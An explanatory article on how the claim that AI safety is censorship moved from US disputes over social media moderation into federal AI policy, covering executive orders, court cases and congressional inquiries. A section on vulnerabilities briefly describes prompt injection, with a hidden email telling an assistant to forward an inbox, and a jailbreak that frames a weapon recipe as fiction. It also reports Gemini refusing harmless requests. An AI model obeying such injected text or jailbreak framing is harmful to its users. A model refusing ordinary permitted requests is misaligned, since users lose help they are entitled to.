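# The claim that AI safety is censorship, and its effect on US security policy

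## Terms, agencies and a short chronology

On 6 June 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity. The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025), said that federal work on the cybersecurity of artificial intelligence (AI) would turn "towards identifying and managing vulnerabilities, rather than censorship". The wording implies that earlier federal work had been at least partly censorship. Since about 2023 some American politicians, officials and investors had made a similar charge against AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm. They carried it over from an older dispute about how social media companies remove posts.

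Few people object to searching software for flaws, but deciding what a chatbot may tell its users looks like a different activity, one that touches on free speech. If the two can be separated, a government can keep one and drop the other. But the usual fix for a security flaw in a chatbot may be to stop it from producing certain text, in which case an instruction to drop "censorship" could weaken security or change nothing. Much of the argument has been about a few words that the participants use in different senses.

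### What "AI safety" has meant

The term "AI safety" has been used for at least three aims. One is to prevent catastrophe or serious misuse. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce to test advanced models in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security and cybersecurity, work that did not concern anyone's opinions. The institute was a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes voluntary technical standards. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten Department of Energy national laboratories among the members.

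Another aim is to keep models from producing biased or offensive material. Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025, gives hostile examples of where this can lead (Federal Register, 2025). In one, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. In another, a model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

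Companies also restrict their models to protect their brands. A retailer may stop its customer-service chatbot from swearing or recommending a competitor's shoes, and may well call this safety work, although neither behavior endangers anyone.

Developers pursue all these aims with much the same tools, chiefly by training the model to refuse. This is one reason why a critic of the effort against bias can seem to attack the effort against catastrophe. A politician who complains that "AI safety" makes chatbots lecture their users has the misgendering answer in mind, but the US AI Safety Institute was organising tests for chemical and biological dangers. President Joe Biden added to the confusion in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes as combining safety, security and civil rights requirements for AI. An opponent of the civil rights requirements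 could hardly avoid attacking the rest. Defenders can exploit the same ambiguity by answering a complaint about slanted chatbots with a warning about bioweapons.

### Censorship in First Amendment law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains government. A company that trains its own chatbot to refuse a request exercises its own discretion, and American constitutional law does not count the refusal as censorship, however irritating or one-sided it is. The same goes for content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, label or demote what its users post. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that current doctrine goes further and protects such decisions as editorial judgment, and that it also protects AI-generated content as speech, harmful or not. On that reading, which Mei thinks has bad consequences for democracy, the constitutional problem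 arises when a government forces a company to restrict content or forbids it from doing so.

In the legal sense, censorship is government suppression of lawful speech, either directly or by coercing a private company to suppress it. The indirect route matters most for AI because companies own the models. Jawboning is the common name for informal government pressure on a private company to change what speech it carries. *Knight Institute Welcomes Supreme Court Decision in NRA v. Vullo*, a statement from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, uses the word as a synonym for coercion. Others use it for any informal pressure, including pressure officials may lawfully apply.

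Officials may persuade private parties to suppress speech but may not coerce them, and the leading recent authority on the distinction is the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. After the school shooting at Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, she met executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, Vullo told them that the department would be less interested in pursuing unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. In April Vullo sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA. Lloyd's later paid a $5 million fine in a settlement with the department over NRA insurance programmes.

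A federal appeals court held that this was permissible government speech and ordinary law enforcement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Because the case had not reached trial, the justices assumed that the NRA's allegations were true, and they sent the case back without deciding whether Vullo had done these things. Under their test, courts consider whether an official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably convey "a threat of adverse government action in order to punish or suppress" someone's speech. Lower courts look at four things: the official's choice of words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive, but the official's power matters a good deal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in the opinion that a recipient would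 react differently to a strongly worded letter from a federal prosecutor than to one from an out-of-state school board.

The ruling also leaves officials free to criticise speech, even forcefully, in the hope of changing minds, but it recognises that an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. Suppose a federal tester tells a developer that its model gives usable help with a nerve agent and asks for a fix. That is persuasion if no penalty is in view. If the tester adds that an investigation of the company might then be dropped, the conversation begins to resemble the one with Lloyd's, although a court would still have to ask whether the official aimed to suppress lawful speech. The Court did not say whether federal pressure on social media companies had become coercive, because it decided that case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), on other grounds.

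Trump's own documents use "censorship" in more than one sense. Executive Order 14149, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (Federal Register, 2025), uses it in a sense close to the legal one, accusing the previous administration of putting "substantial coercive pressure" on platforms to suppress speech. In that order, Trump forbade conduct that would *unconstitutionally* abridge Americans' speech, which the Constitution already forbade, and also ordered an investigation of the previous four years. The June 2025 statement uses the word much more loosely, and identifies no suppressed speech and no official who coerced anybody. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump asked for a national AI framework under which "censorship is prevented", but did not define the word.

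### Output restrictions and vulnerabilities

An output restriction is any measure that stops an AI model from producing certain content, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its answers before the user sees them. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in an AI system that lets someone make it act against its owner's or user's interests.

AI systems have introduced new kinds of vulnerability. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an email might contain white text on a white background that tells an AI assistant summarising the inbox to forward all of it to a stranger. If the assistant complies, the owner loses private data, and no one's freedom of speech is involved. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer has tried to block. For example, a user might request a weapon recipe by presenting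 it as a scene in a novel.

Vulnerability management is the routine of finding, recording, sharing and fixing such flaws. Trump laid out a version of it in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Three federal departments were to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, who would take part voluntarily. It would coordinate software scanning, confirm flaws, prioritize repairs and distribute patches.

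Prompt injection fits this routine of recording and fixing flaws fairly well, but jailbreaks fit it awkwardly. A jailbreak defeats an output restriction, so anyone who records it as a flaw accepts that the restriction is worth defending, and the fix usually tightens the restriction. Few people mind this when the blocked output is a recipe for a nerve agent. But when it is a rude joke about a senator, critics of AI safety would call the fix censorship, in their looser usage of the word.

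People have taken four positions on this difficulty. Some say federal AI safety policy before 2025 was censorship, because officials used safety as a reason to press companies to limit lawful speech. Others would keep government testing for dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons but remove any federal say over opinions. Many security specialists doubt that the two can be separated, because a language model acts by producing text, so guarding against these dangers means limiting text. Some critics of the Trump administration call its own policy censorship, saying it uses federal power to push companies towards the government's preferred views.

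### What each kind of document can compel

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines executive orders as presidential directives that require officials within the executive branch to take or stop some action. Orders 14149, 14306 and 14409 all end with nearly the same clauses, which require agencies to act consistently with existing law and within available funds, and create no right to sue if they fail to. A later president can revoke or amend an order at will.

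A president cannot change a statute or repeal a state law by order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced that on 29 September 2026 Trump told agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions did not change. Trump objected to state AI laws, including Colorado's, in Executive Order 14365, but he could act against them only indirectly, through a Justice Department task force to sue the states, conditions on some federal broadband money, and a request for draft legislation to put to Congress.

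Executive orders affect private companies mostly through federal purchasing. In Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told agencies to work towards a rule requiring internet-connected consumer products sold to the government to carry a security label from January 2027. The rule would not apply to companies that don't sell to the government. In Executive Order 14409, Trump specified that the provisions on new AI models must not be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

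A fact sheet is the White House's summary of an order. It is not legally binding, and its wording can differ greatly from the order's. The word "censorship" appears in the fact sheet of 6 June 2025 but not in the order it summarises. A year later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described Executive Order 14319 as preventing the government from using models with ideological biases. The order is narrower. According to the summary of AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, it covers the language models that agencies buy, allows for technical limits and permits exceptions for national security systems.

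The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. Its memoranda bind agencies and do not directly bind companies. But an agency may have to write a memorandum's terms into its contracts, and a company that wants the contract must then accept them. Executive Order 14319 works this way, since Trump left it to OMB to issue the guidance that puts the order into practice.

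NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but it becomes compulsory when someone with authority requires its use. Federal law and OMB policy, for example, require federal agencies to use NIST's main catalogue of security controls. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure. It can issue Binding Operational Directives, which are compulsory for civilian federal agencies but not for private firms.

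CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the NIST centre that tests AI models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By November 2026, after the order on "Super Intelligence", its web page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. On that page, NIST describes voluntary agreements with developers and tests that concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A developer may decline, at least formally, but the test in *Vullo* bears on whether a company that hopes for federal contracts feels free to do so.

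### Chronology

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI; Trump revokes it in January 2025.
- 16 January 2025: Biden signs Executive Order 14144, on cybersecurity, four days before leaving office; many of its efforts never start, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).
- 20 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14149, against federal censorship of online speech.
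- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".
- 6 June 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14306, which amends Order 14144 and adds AI flaws to agencies' existing vulnerability management.
- 23 July 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14319, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on the language models that agencies buy.
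- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws, including any that make models alter "truthful outputs".
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up the vulnerability clearinghouse and a voluntary scheme for government access, before release, to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by a classified test.

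## How the dispute over social media moderation reached AI policy, 2020 to early 2025

### False election posts and the cybersecurity agency

Congress created CISA in November 2018 by unanimous votes in both chambers, and Trump signed the bill. The agency was to help protect critical infrastructure, a category to which the Obama administration had added election systems after the 2016 election. CISA officials came to think that a false post about voting could spoil an election much as an attack on a voter database could, so they began passing reports of such posts to social media companies.

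CISA officials called the practice "switchboarding". A county official who saw a post giving the wrong election date, for example, would report it to CISA, which forwarded the report to the platform. The platform's staff then decided whether the post broke the company's rules. In 2020, when Trump was president, CISA attached a note explaining that the report was not its own and that it recommended no particular action. Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's secretary of homeland security, later testified that CISA had practiced switchboarding in 2018 and 2020 but had since stopped. In a letter to Mayorkas, the House Judiciary Committee (2023) disputed when it had stopped, citing messages from February 2021 in which CISA officials flagged alleged disinformation about domestic elections to Facebook.

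CISA also worked with outside researchers. In the summer of 2020 Stanford University, the University of Washington, the Atlantic Council (a think tank) and Graphika (a firm that analyses social networks) formed the Election Integrity Partnership, an idea that came partly from Stanford students who had interned at CISA. Its analysts collected false or misleading claims about voting, some of them sent in by election officials, and reported the worst to the platforms. The partnership wrote in *The Long Fuse* (March 2021) that its files covered 4,832 web addresses and that platforms acted on about 35% of those it reported, mostly by adding a label. Critics later charged that the partnership had got 22 million tweets censored, but that figure came from the researchers' post-election count of tweets about the stories they had studied.

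In the autumn of 2025, Senate staff working for Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued that some of this was censorship in the strict sense, where officials coerce a company. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, they accused CISA of pressuring platforms to act against protected speech without authority from Congress. The companies' replies, which the staff printed at the back, give that charge little support. Meta wrote that its moderation decisions were its own. Google recalled that officials at the regular meetings generally did not raise individual posts, and Yahoo and Reddit answered that CISA's contacts with them had nothing to do with content on their sites. CISA officials similarly said that they had helped states notify platforms and had never instructed or coerced anyone, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. Both the companies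 and the officials had reason to play the contacts down. Still, CISA could not regulate or fine the platforms, and the platforms took no action on most of the partnership's reports.

The critics have a stronger case about CISA's remit. Congress created the agency to protect networks, but a task force against foreign influence, which the Department of Homeland Security had started earlier, became part of it and came to handle posts by Americans. The agency's vocabulary also widened to include a category for true statements. A guide it wrote for election officials covered misinformation, disinformation and "malinformation", which it defined as material that is "factual, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate".

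### Missouri v. Biden

In May 2022 the attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana, Eric Schmitt and Jeff Landry, sued Biden and dozens of federal officials. Five social media users joined them: three doctors, the publisher of a news website, and Jill Hines, who ran a Louisiana group that opposed pandemic restrictions. They alleged that the White House, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and CISA had pushed platforms into suppressing posts about covid and the 2020 election. Their best evidence concerned the White House. In 2021 its staff sent Facebook angry emails about vaccine posts, Biden said in public that platforms were "killing people", and a White House aide talked of reviewing the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over what users post.

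On 4 July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, issued an injunction with ten prohibitions on contact between agencies and platforms. An appeals court reduced these to one, which barred officials from coercing platforms or significantly encouraging them to remove protected speech. The appeals court left CISA out of the order in September, then restored it in October after reconsidering. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction later that month and took the case, by then called *Murthy v. Missouri*.

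On 26 June 2024 the justices threw out the lower courts' rulings by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing. A plaintiff in federal court must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy, and for an injunction the injury must lie in the future. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that platforms had their own reasons to moderate, had started before the officials contacted them, and often turned requests down. A plaintiff therefore had to connect a particular official with a particular platform's restriction of that plaintiff's posts, and none had. Hines came closest, but Facebook had acted against Hines's pages before almost all of its exchanges with the White House and the CDC. An injunction was also unlikely to change what the platforms did next.

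Barrett also wrote in a footnote that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be clearly wrong. Doughty had written, for instance, that Twitter created a special channel for censorship requests. According to the record, a White House official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and the company had pointed the official to a form for reporting similar problems.

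Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. They thought Hines had standing, so they went on to the First Amendment question and concluded that at least one plaintiff deserved to win, National Review reported. Alito argued that the White House had been subtler than the official in *Vullo*, a case decided four weeks earlier, but just as coercive, and more dangerous because its officials held higher office.

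Commentators disagreed about what the ruling meant. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory — and a Blow Against Conspiracy Theories* (2024) treated it as a rebuke to the plaintiffs' whole story. Sperry's *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* (2024) concluded that "challenging backdoor censorship just got a lot harder". Both readings had some basis. The majority plainly distrusted the trial judge's account of the facts, but it did not hold that the officials had behaved lawfully, and it set a standard of proof that few users could meet. Anyone who blamed a federal agency for a chatbot's refusals would face the same difficulty, since developers also have commercial reasons to train models to refuse. People who believed the censorship allegation now had little hope of proving it in court, and they took it to Congress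 and to the 2024 campaign.

*Missouri v. Biden* ended in a settlement in March 2026. By then Trump's own Justice Department was defending the case, and Trump had already declared in Order 14149 that the charge was true. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* records that the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA accepted a court order not to coerce social media companies into removing content. The Louisiana Attorney General announced that the state could enforce the order against the federal government.

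Schmitt, by now a senator, went further. According to the headline of the Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), the settlement concluded that the government had censored protected speech. That overstates what a consent decree can do, because the parties write it and a judge approves it without trying the facts. The government admitted no wrongdoing, according to Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms*. The order lasts ten years and protects only the individual plaintiffs and officials of the two states, on five named platforms, none of which is an AI developer's chatbot. The Justice Department (2026) has also settled *Berenson v. Biden*, a related suit by a writer whom Twitter had banned over posts about covid vaccines.

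### The House investigations

While the lawsuit went through the courts, House Republicans were gathering documents. Jim Jordan of Ohio became chairman of the Judiciary Committee in January 2023 and also led its new subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government. That June, the committee and subcommittee published a staff report on CISA. It contained emails and meeting notes from a group of outside advisers, including academics and a former Twitter executive, whom CISA had asked how to deal with false information. In one email, an adviser predicted that outsiders would soon notice the group and ask questions. A second report, in November 2023, covered the Election Integrity Partnership. It drew on the partnership's own tickets, which the committee had obtained from Stanford and which showed post by post what the researchers had reported. The two reports made a good deal of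 primary material public, whatever the merits of the commentary around it.

The report of 6 February 2024 concerned the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American university research. The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators had counted nearly $40 million in grants for AI tools against misinformation, including $750,000 for WiseDex, a University of Michigan project to help platforms find posts that broke their misinformation rules. In notes for a pitch, the Michigan team had offered to relieve the companies of the "responsibility of censorship", a phrase Republicans have quoted since. In an earlier, broader count, Cruz's staff had found more than a hundred grants worth over $66 million. One, for $5 million, paid for a University of Wisconsin "dashboard" that officials could use to spot and correct rumours on social media.

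Jordan subpoenaed the NSF hours after the report came out, complaining that the agency had withheld the most important records, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). The evidence for censorship in the strict sense is thin, since a grant pays for a tool and does not oblige any platform to use it. But the NSF report matters to the later history because the committee used it to attach the word "censorship" to AI, which then meant software that helps to censor people. Trump had used the word this way at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, promising to cancel Biden's AI order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". Within a year, politicians were instead using it to mean the restrictions that developers and officials place on the AI itself.

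Both meanings appear in the committee's December 2024 report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee, presents it as a sequel to the NSF report in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. In her account, taxpayers had been paying for AI that censors, and now the government wanted control over AI as well. The committee was still looking for the companies' correspondence on the second half of the charge when the new Congress began. On 13 March 2025, Jordan wrote to 16 firms asking about "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies", the label in the House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*. Some newspapers called these subpoenas, but the committee logged them as letters, and its list up to July 2026 includes no later letter under that label. The committee had published its two CISA-related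 reports after it had the documents, but it published its conclusion on AI before it had the companies' correspondence.

### From moderation to models

Marc Andreessen had linked the two subjects before these letters, in a June 2023 essay titled *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI companies, and sat on Meta's board. The essay accepted some limits on content, such as those on child abuse images and incitement to violence. But Andreessen argued that once a company builds the machinery to enforce such limits, agencies and activists press to extend it to "hate speech" and then to "misinformation". Andreessen said this had happened on social media and predicted that it would happen to AI in the name of "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The essay urged readers not to "let the thought police suppress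 AI", arguing that the stakes would be higher than on social media because people would come to rely on AI for almost everything.

This slippery-slope argument is stronger than most because CISA had already expanded its work from foreign influence to domestic posts, and from false claims to true ones out of context. That doesn't mean every body with a narrow mandate will do the same. Andreessen also had a financial interest in the question, as an investor in companies that federal rules would bind. In interviews in late 2024, he added that Biden officials had said in private meetings that spring that they meant to leave advanced AI to a few large firms under close government control. That claim rests on the recollections of people who attended.

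The best-known example came in February 2024, when users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that it drew people of several races when asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 or America's founding fathers, and sometimes refused to draw white people at all. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, called the results unacceptable.

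No one has produced evidence that an official asked Google for any of this. The episode involved an output restriction and a clumsy adjustment that the company chose for itself and dropped when customers ridiculed it, which is not censorship in the strict sense. Yet it did more than any subpoena to persuade people that a chatbot could have a political slant, and that its makers might add the slant deliberately and call it responsibility. It also gave critics of AI safety an example unrelated to election officials or covid.

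Cruz took up the subject that year in the Senate, where he was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. In July 2024 the committee approved a bill that would have established the AI Safety Institute in law. Cruz opposed it, and MeriTalk reported the complaint that NIST's new guidance on generative AI counted misinformation, environmental impacts and the "amplification" of historical biases among the "extraordinary" risks. In September Cruz wrote to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had helped to draft Biden's AI order. He asked, among other things, for a list of RAND's federal grants relating to "misinformation, malinformation, disinformation, or AI", according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). The first three of those terms come from the CISA dispute.

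In a letter to the Justice Department, made public in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz also linked Europe's treatment of Elon Musk's platform X over alleged misinformation to "censorship-enabling" restrictions on American AI companies. Cruz cited a treaty on AI and an April 2024 agreement with Britain as examples of foreign influence. Cruz himself described the British agreement as aligning the two countries' methods for evaluating AI models. That is very different from telling X what to remove, and the objection holds only if one assumes that evaluations are the first step towards control of content.

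The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and to support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". It did not mention testing models for chemical or cyber risks, or indicate whether a Republican president would keep the AI Safety Institute.

### What carried over

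Some of the same agencies appear in both disputes, though the connection is looser than Cruz's staff claim. The clearest case is the NSF, which funded the moderation tools and also ran the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers access to computing power. Cruz's staff thought the resource was heading in the same direction as the moderation tools. As an example, they cited a grant to a Berkeley project on how well language models measure such things as income inequality or the representation of race in stories. It's hard to see how such a project would restrict what any model produces.

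An odder link runs through CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security. Its inspector general had recommended a single departmental strategy against disinformation on social media, and closed the matter in 2023 after the department produced a memo setting up a legal group on "emerging technology". The group never met. In May 2024 the department's general counsel, Jonathan Meyer, re-established it and expected it to spend much of its time on AI. A group set up in response to concerns about disinformation had thus become an AI body, at least on paper. But the memos dealt with legal advice on the department's own use of AI and with threats from its misuse, and Cruz's staff were left to argue that a regime for monitoring AI outputs was "plausible" and "only a matter of time". NIST, the agency at the centre of federal AI safety work, took no part in the switchboarding of 2020.

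The companies overlap much more. On 26 February 2025 Jordan subpoenaed eight firms about foreign censorship of American speech, and five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) were among the 16 that received the AI letters two weeks later. In between, Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, received another subpoena about the Biden administration. Musk's xAI was not among the 16, and Musk was working for Trump at the time. A year later, xAI and OpenAI appeared in the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), which treated social media platforms and AI developers as a single group that European officials might pressure.

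These firms' earlier statements about moderation made the suspicion reasonable. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Jordan in August 2024 that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company to censor posts about covid, including humour and satire, and that Meta should have resisted more openly. He added that the decisions had been Meta's own. A company that had given way on posts, even partly, might well do so again over a model's answers, so Jordan's letters were a sensible way to look for evidence of pressure on AI developers.

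The people who wrote AI guidance also adopted the terms "harm", "bias" and "misinformation", which content moderators had used for years, often because they had worked on the same problems. NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI lists twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, information security, "harmful bias" and "information integrity", which covers disinformation campaigns. Readers who had followed *Missouri v. Biden* recognized the last two, which made them suspicious of the rest. Critics came to treat the vocabulary as a warning sign. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* called "algorithmic discrimination" "an alarmist phrase" whose purpose was to justify policing algorithms. This seems the most important of the four channels, because it let people who had never read an AI safety test infer what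 was in it. It also caused the worst confusion, since testers used "harm" in ways that had nothing to do with opinions.

The same people were often involved in both disputes. Jordan ran the inquiries into CISA, the NSF and the AI companies. Cruz's office investigated the NSF's misinformation grants in 2023 and the AI order in 2024, then combined the two in a single report. In it, his staff warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were turning to AI and asked Congress to put guardrails on CAISI before considering any new AI regulation. Schmitt took the states' lawsuit to court and then entered the Senate. All three had spent years collecting evidence, some good and some poor, that a federal programme with a protective name might be used against conservatives, and they already believed this when they turned to AI.

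### January and February 2025

On 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, 14110, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The same day he signed Order 14149, which dealt with the older dispute over social media moderation. It adopted the account given by the plaintiffs in *Missouri v. Biden* and accused the previous administration of infringing protected speech under the guise of fighting misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, the three terms used in CISA's guide. The order did not mention AI, and was followed by cuts at CISA.

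Order 14179 followed three days later. In it, Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend or revise whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The stated goals included "human flourishing", as in the party platform. The order does not contain the word "censorship", but the concern with speech reappears in its call for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In Order 14149 Trump had told the government not to interfere with what private companies carry, whereas the new aim concerned what private companies make, and someone would have to judge whether they had met it. Trump did not define ideological bias or give a method for detecting it. Order 14319 offered a definition six months later, for the models that agencies buy.

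Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to foreign governments on 11 February, at a summit on AI in Paris. He told them he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the subject of an earlier summit in Britain. He recalled the chatbot that depicted George Washington as black and put women in the trenches of the First World War, and concluded that American AI must be free of ideological bias and must never restrict citizens' right to free speech. He also objected to European rules that made platforms police "so-called misinformation". He said that preventing a predator from preying on a child online was very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government thinks is false.

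Vice President Vance's speech brought together the disputes over the Gemini pictures, the European rules for platforms and the purpose of AI safety summits. He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and he warned against partnering with authoritarian governments that might use the technology to infiltrate other countries' information infrastructure. He did not say whether a government test of a model's knowledge of nerve agents would count as security or as censorship.

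The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration. Three days after the speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

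## The view that federal AI safety policy was censorship

The most detailed version of this view comes from the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against liberal bias in the news and technology industries. In March 2025 its free-speech project published a list of 57 "censorship initiatives" from the Biden years, which it said ranged from coercing social media platforms to paying organisations that wanted to silence conservatives (MRC Free Speech America, 2025).

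Three consecutive entries on MRC Free Speech America's list deal with AI. Number 7 is Biden's Executive Order 14110. Number 8 is "The AI Speech Codes" (*Initiative #8*, 2025), which the group blames on the State Department and other agencies. A later article (MRC Free Speech America, 2026) cites as evidence more than $3 million in State Department grants against disinformation and "hate". In number 9 (*Initiative #9*, 2025), the group accuses the government of colluding with developers on a "censorship-minded AI model" and the Justice Department of perverting antitrust law to the same end. Few lawyers would call a lax antitrust policy censorship, but the group uses the word for almost any federal action that might leave conservatives with fewer outlets.

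David Sacks, an investor, took the argument into the White House as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In December 2024, after Trump had picked him for the job, he shared a clip of Andreessen calling AI a censorship machine and added "Make Orwell Fiction Again" (MRC Free Speech America, 2024). In November 2025, on the podcast of Andreessen's firm, Sacks called "woke AI" too trivial a name for the danger (a16z, *David Sacks*, 2025). He preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning systems that lie and rewrite history to serve a political agenda, according to The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*. Sacks also said that a Harris administration would be "using AI to censor us", adding, "That was in the Biden executive order", according to Rude Vulture. By June 2026 Fortune was calling him the former AI czar.

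House Republicans set the precedent for this view. In *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report*, the House Judiciary Committee concluded that platforms had changed their moderation rules because of the White House, and that officials had targeted true information and satire as well as falsehoods. It said the pressure worked because the companies had other business with the administration, which gave the White House leverage. AI developers also want things from the federal government, including contracts and export licences.

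Taken together, these arguments rest on four claims:

1. The federal government tried to shape what AI models say.
2. Its idea of harm went beyond weapons and hacking to lawful speech, such as offensive opinions and disputed facts.
3. Its tests and standards were voluntary in name, but companies that depend on federal goodwill could not safely ignore them.
4. A few models will stand between most people and most information, so a slant in those models will do more damage than the removal of posts ever did.

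If all four claims are true, the government suppressed lawful speech through private companies on a larger scale than in the social media dispute, and this was censorship even in the strict legal sense.

### What Order 14110 asked for

The Media Research Center's reading of the order is unreliable. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about models that anyone can download and to report to the president. MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* describes this as a 270-day pause, encouraged by Biden, in research across the government on whether AI should be open source, and says it gave Google time to catch up with its open-source rivals. The group counts OpenAI among those rivals, although OpenAI was keeping its leading models private. It also says the AI Safety Institute's goal is "developing and disseminating AI safety practices" to restrict the information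 that AI provides, but the group added the part about restricting information itself.

Supporters of this view argue more convincingly that anyone who decides which AI answers are safe has to make subjective judgements about speech. Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives this some support. In its first sections, he named disinformation, along with fraud, discrimination and bias, as a harm that irresponsible use of AI could make worse. He also told agencies to follow eight principles, including one on equity and civil rights.

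The definition of red-teaming matters more than the principles. Red-teaming, a practice from computer security, means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. Under Biden's definition, testers look for "flaws and vulnerabilities, such as harmful or discriminatory outputs", as well as undesirable behavior and risks of misuse. The definition therefore put offensive answers in the same class as exploitable bugs, and the White House's June 2025 summary promised to separate the two. Section 3 of the order defines 33 terms, including "floating-point operation", but not "harmful" or "discriminatory". A discriminatory output can be a decision rather than speech, as when a hiring tool marks down women, but the phrase is broad enough to include a chatbot's tasteless joke.

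That definition mattered because some companies had to report their red-team results to the government. In the order (Federal Register, 2023), Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defence, to make companies report on their largest models. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft and who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. They also had to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST guidance and describe what they had done to improve performance on those tests.

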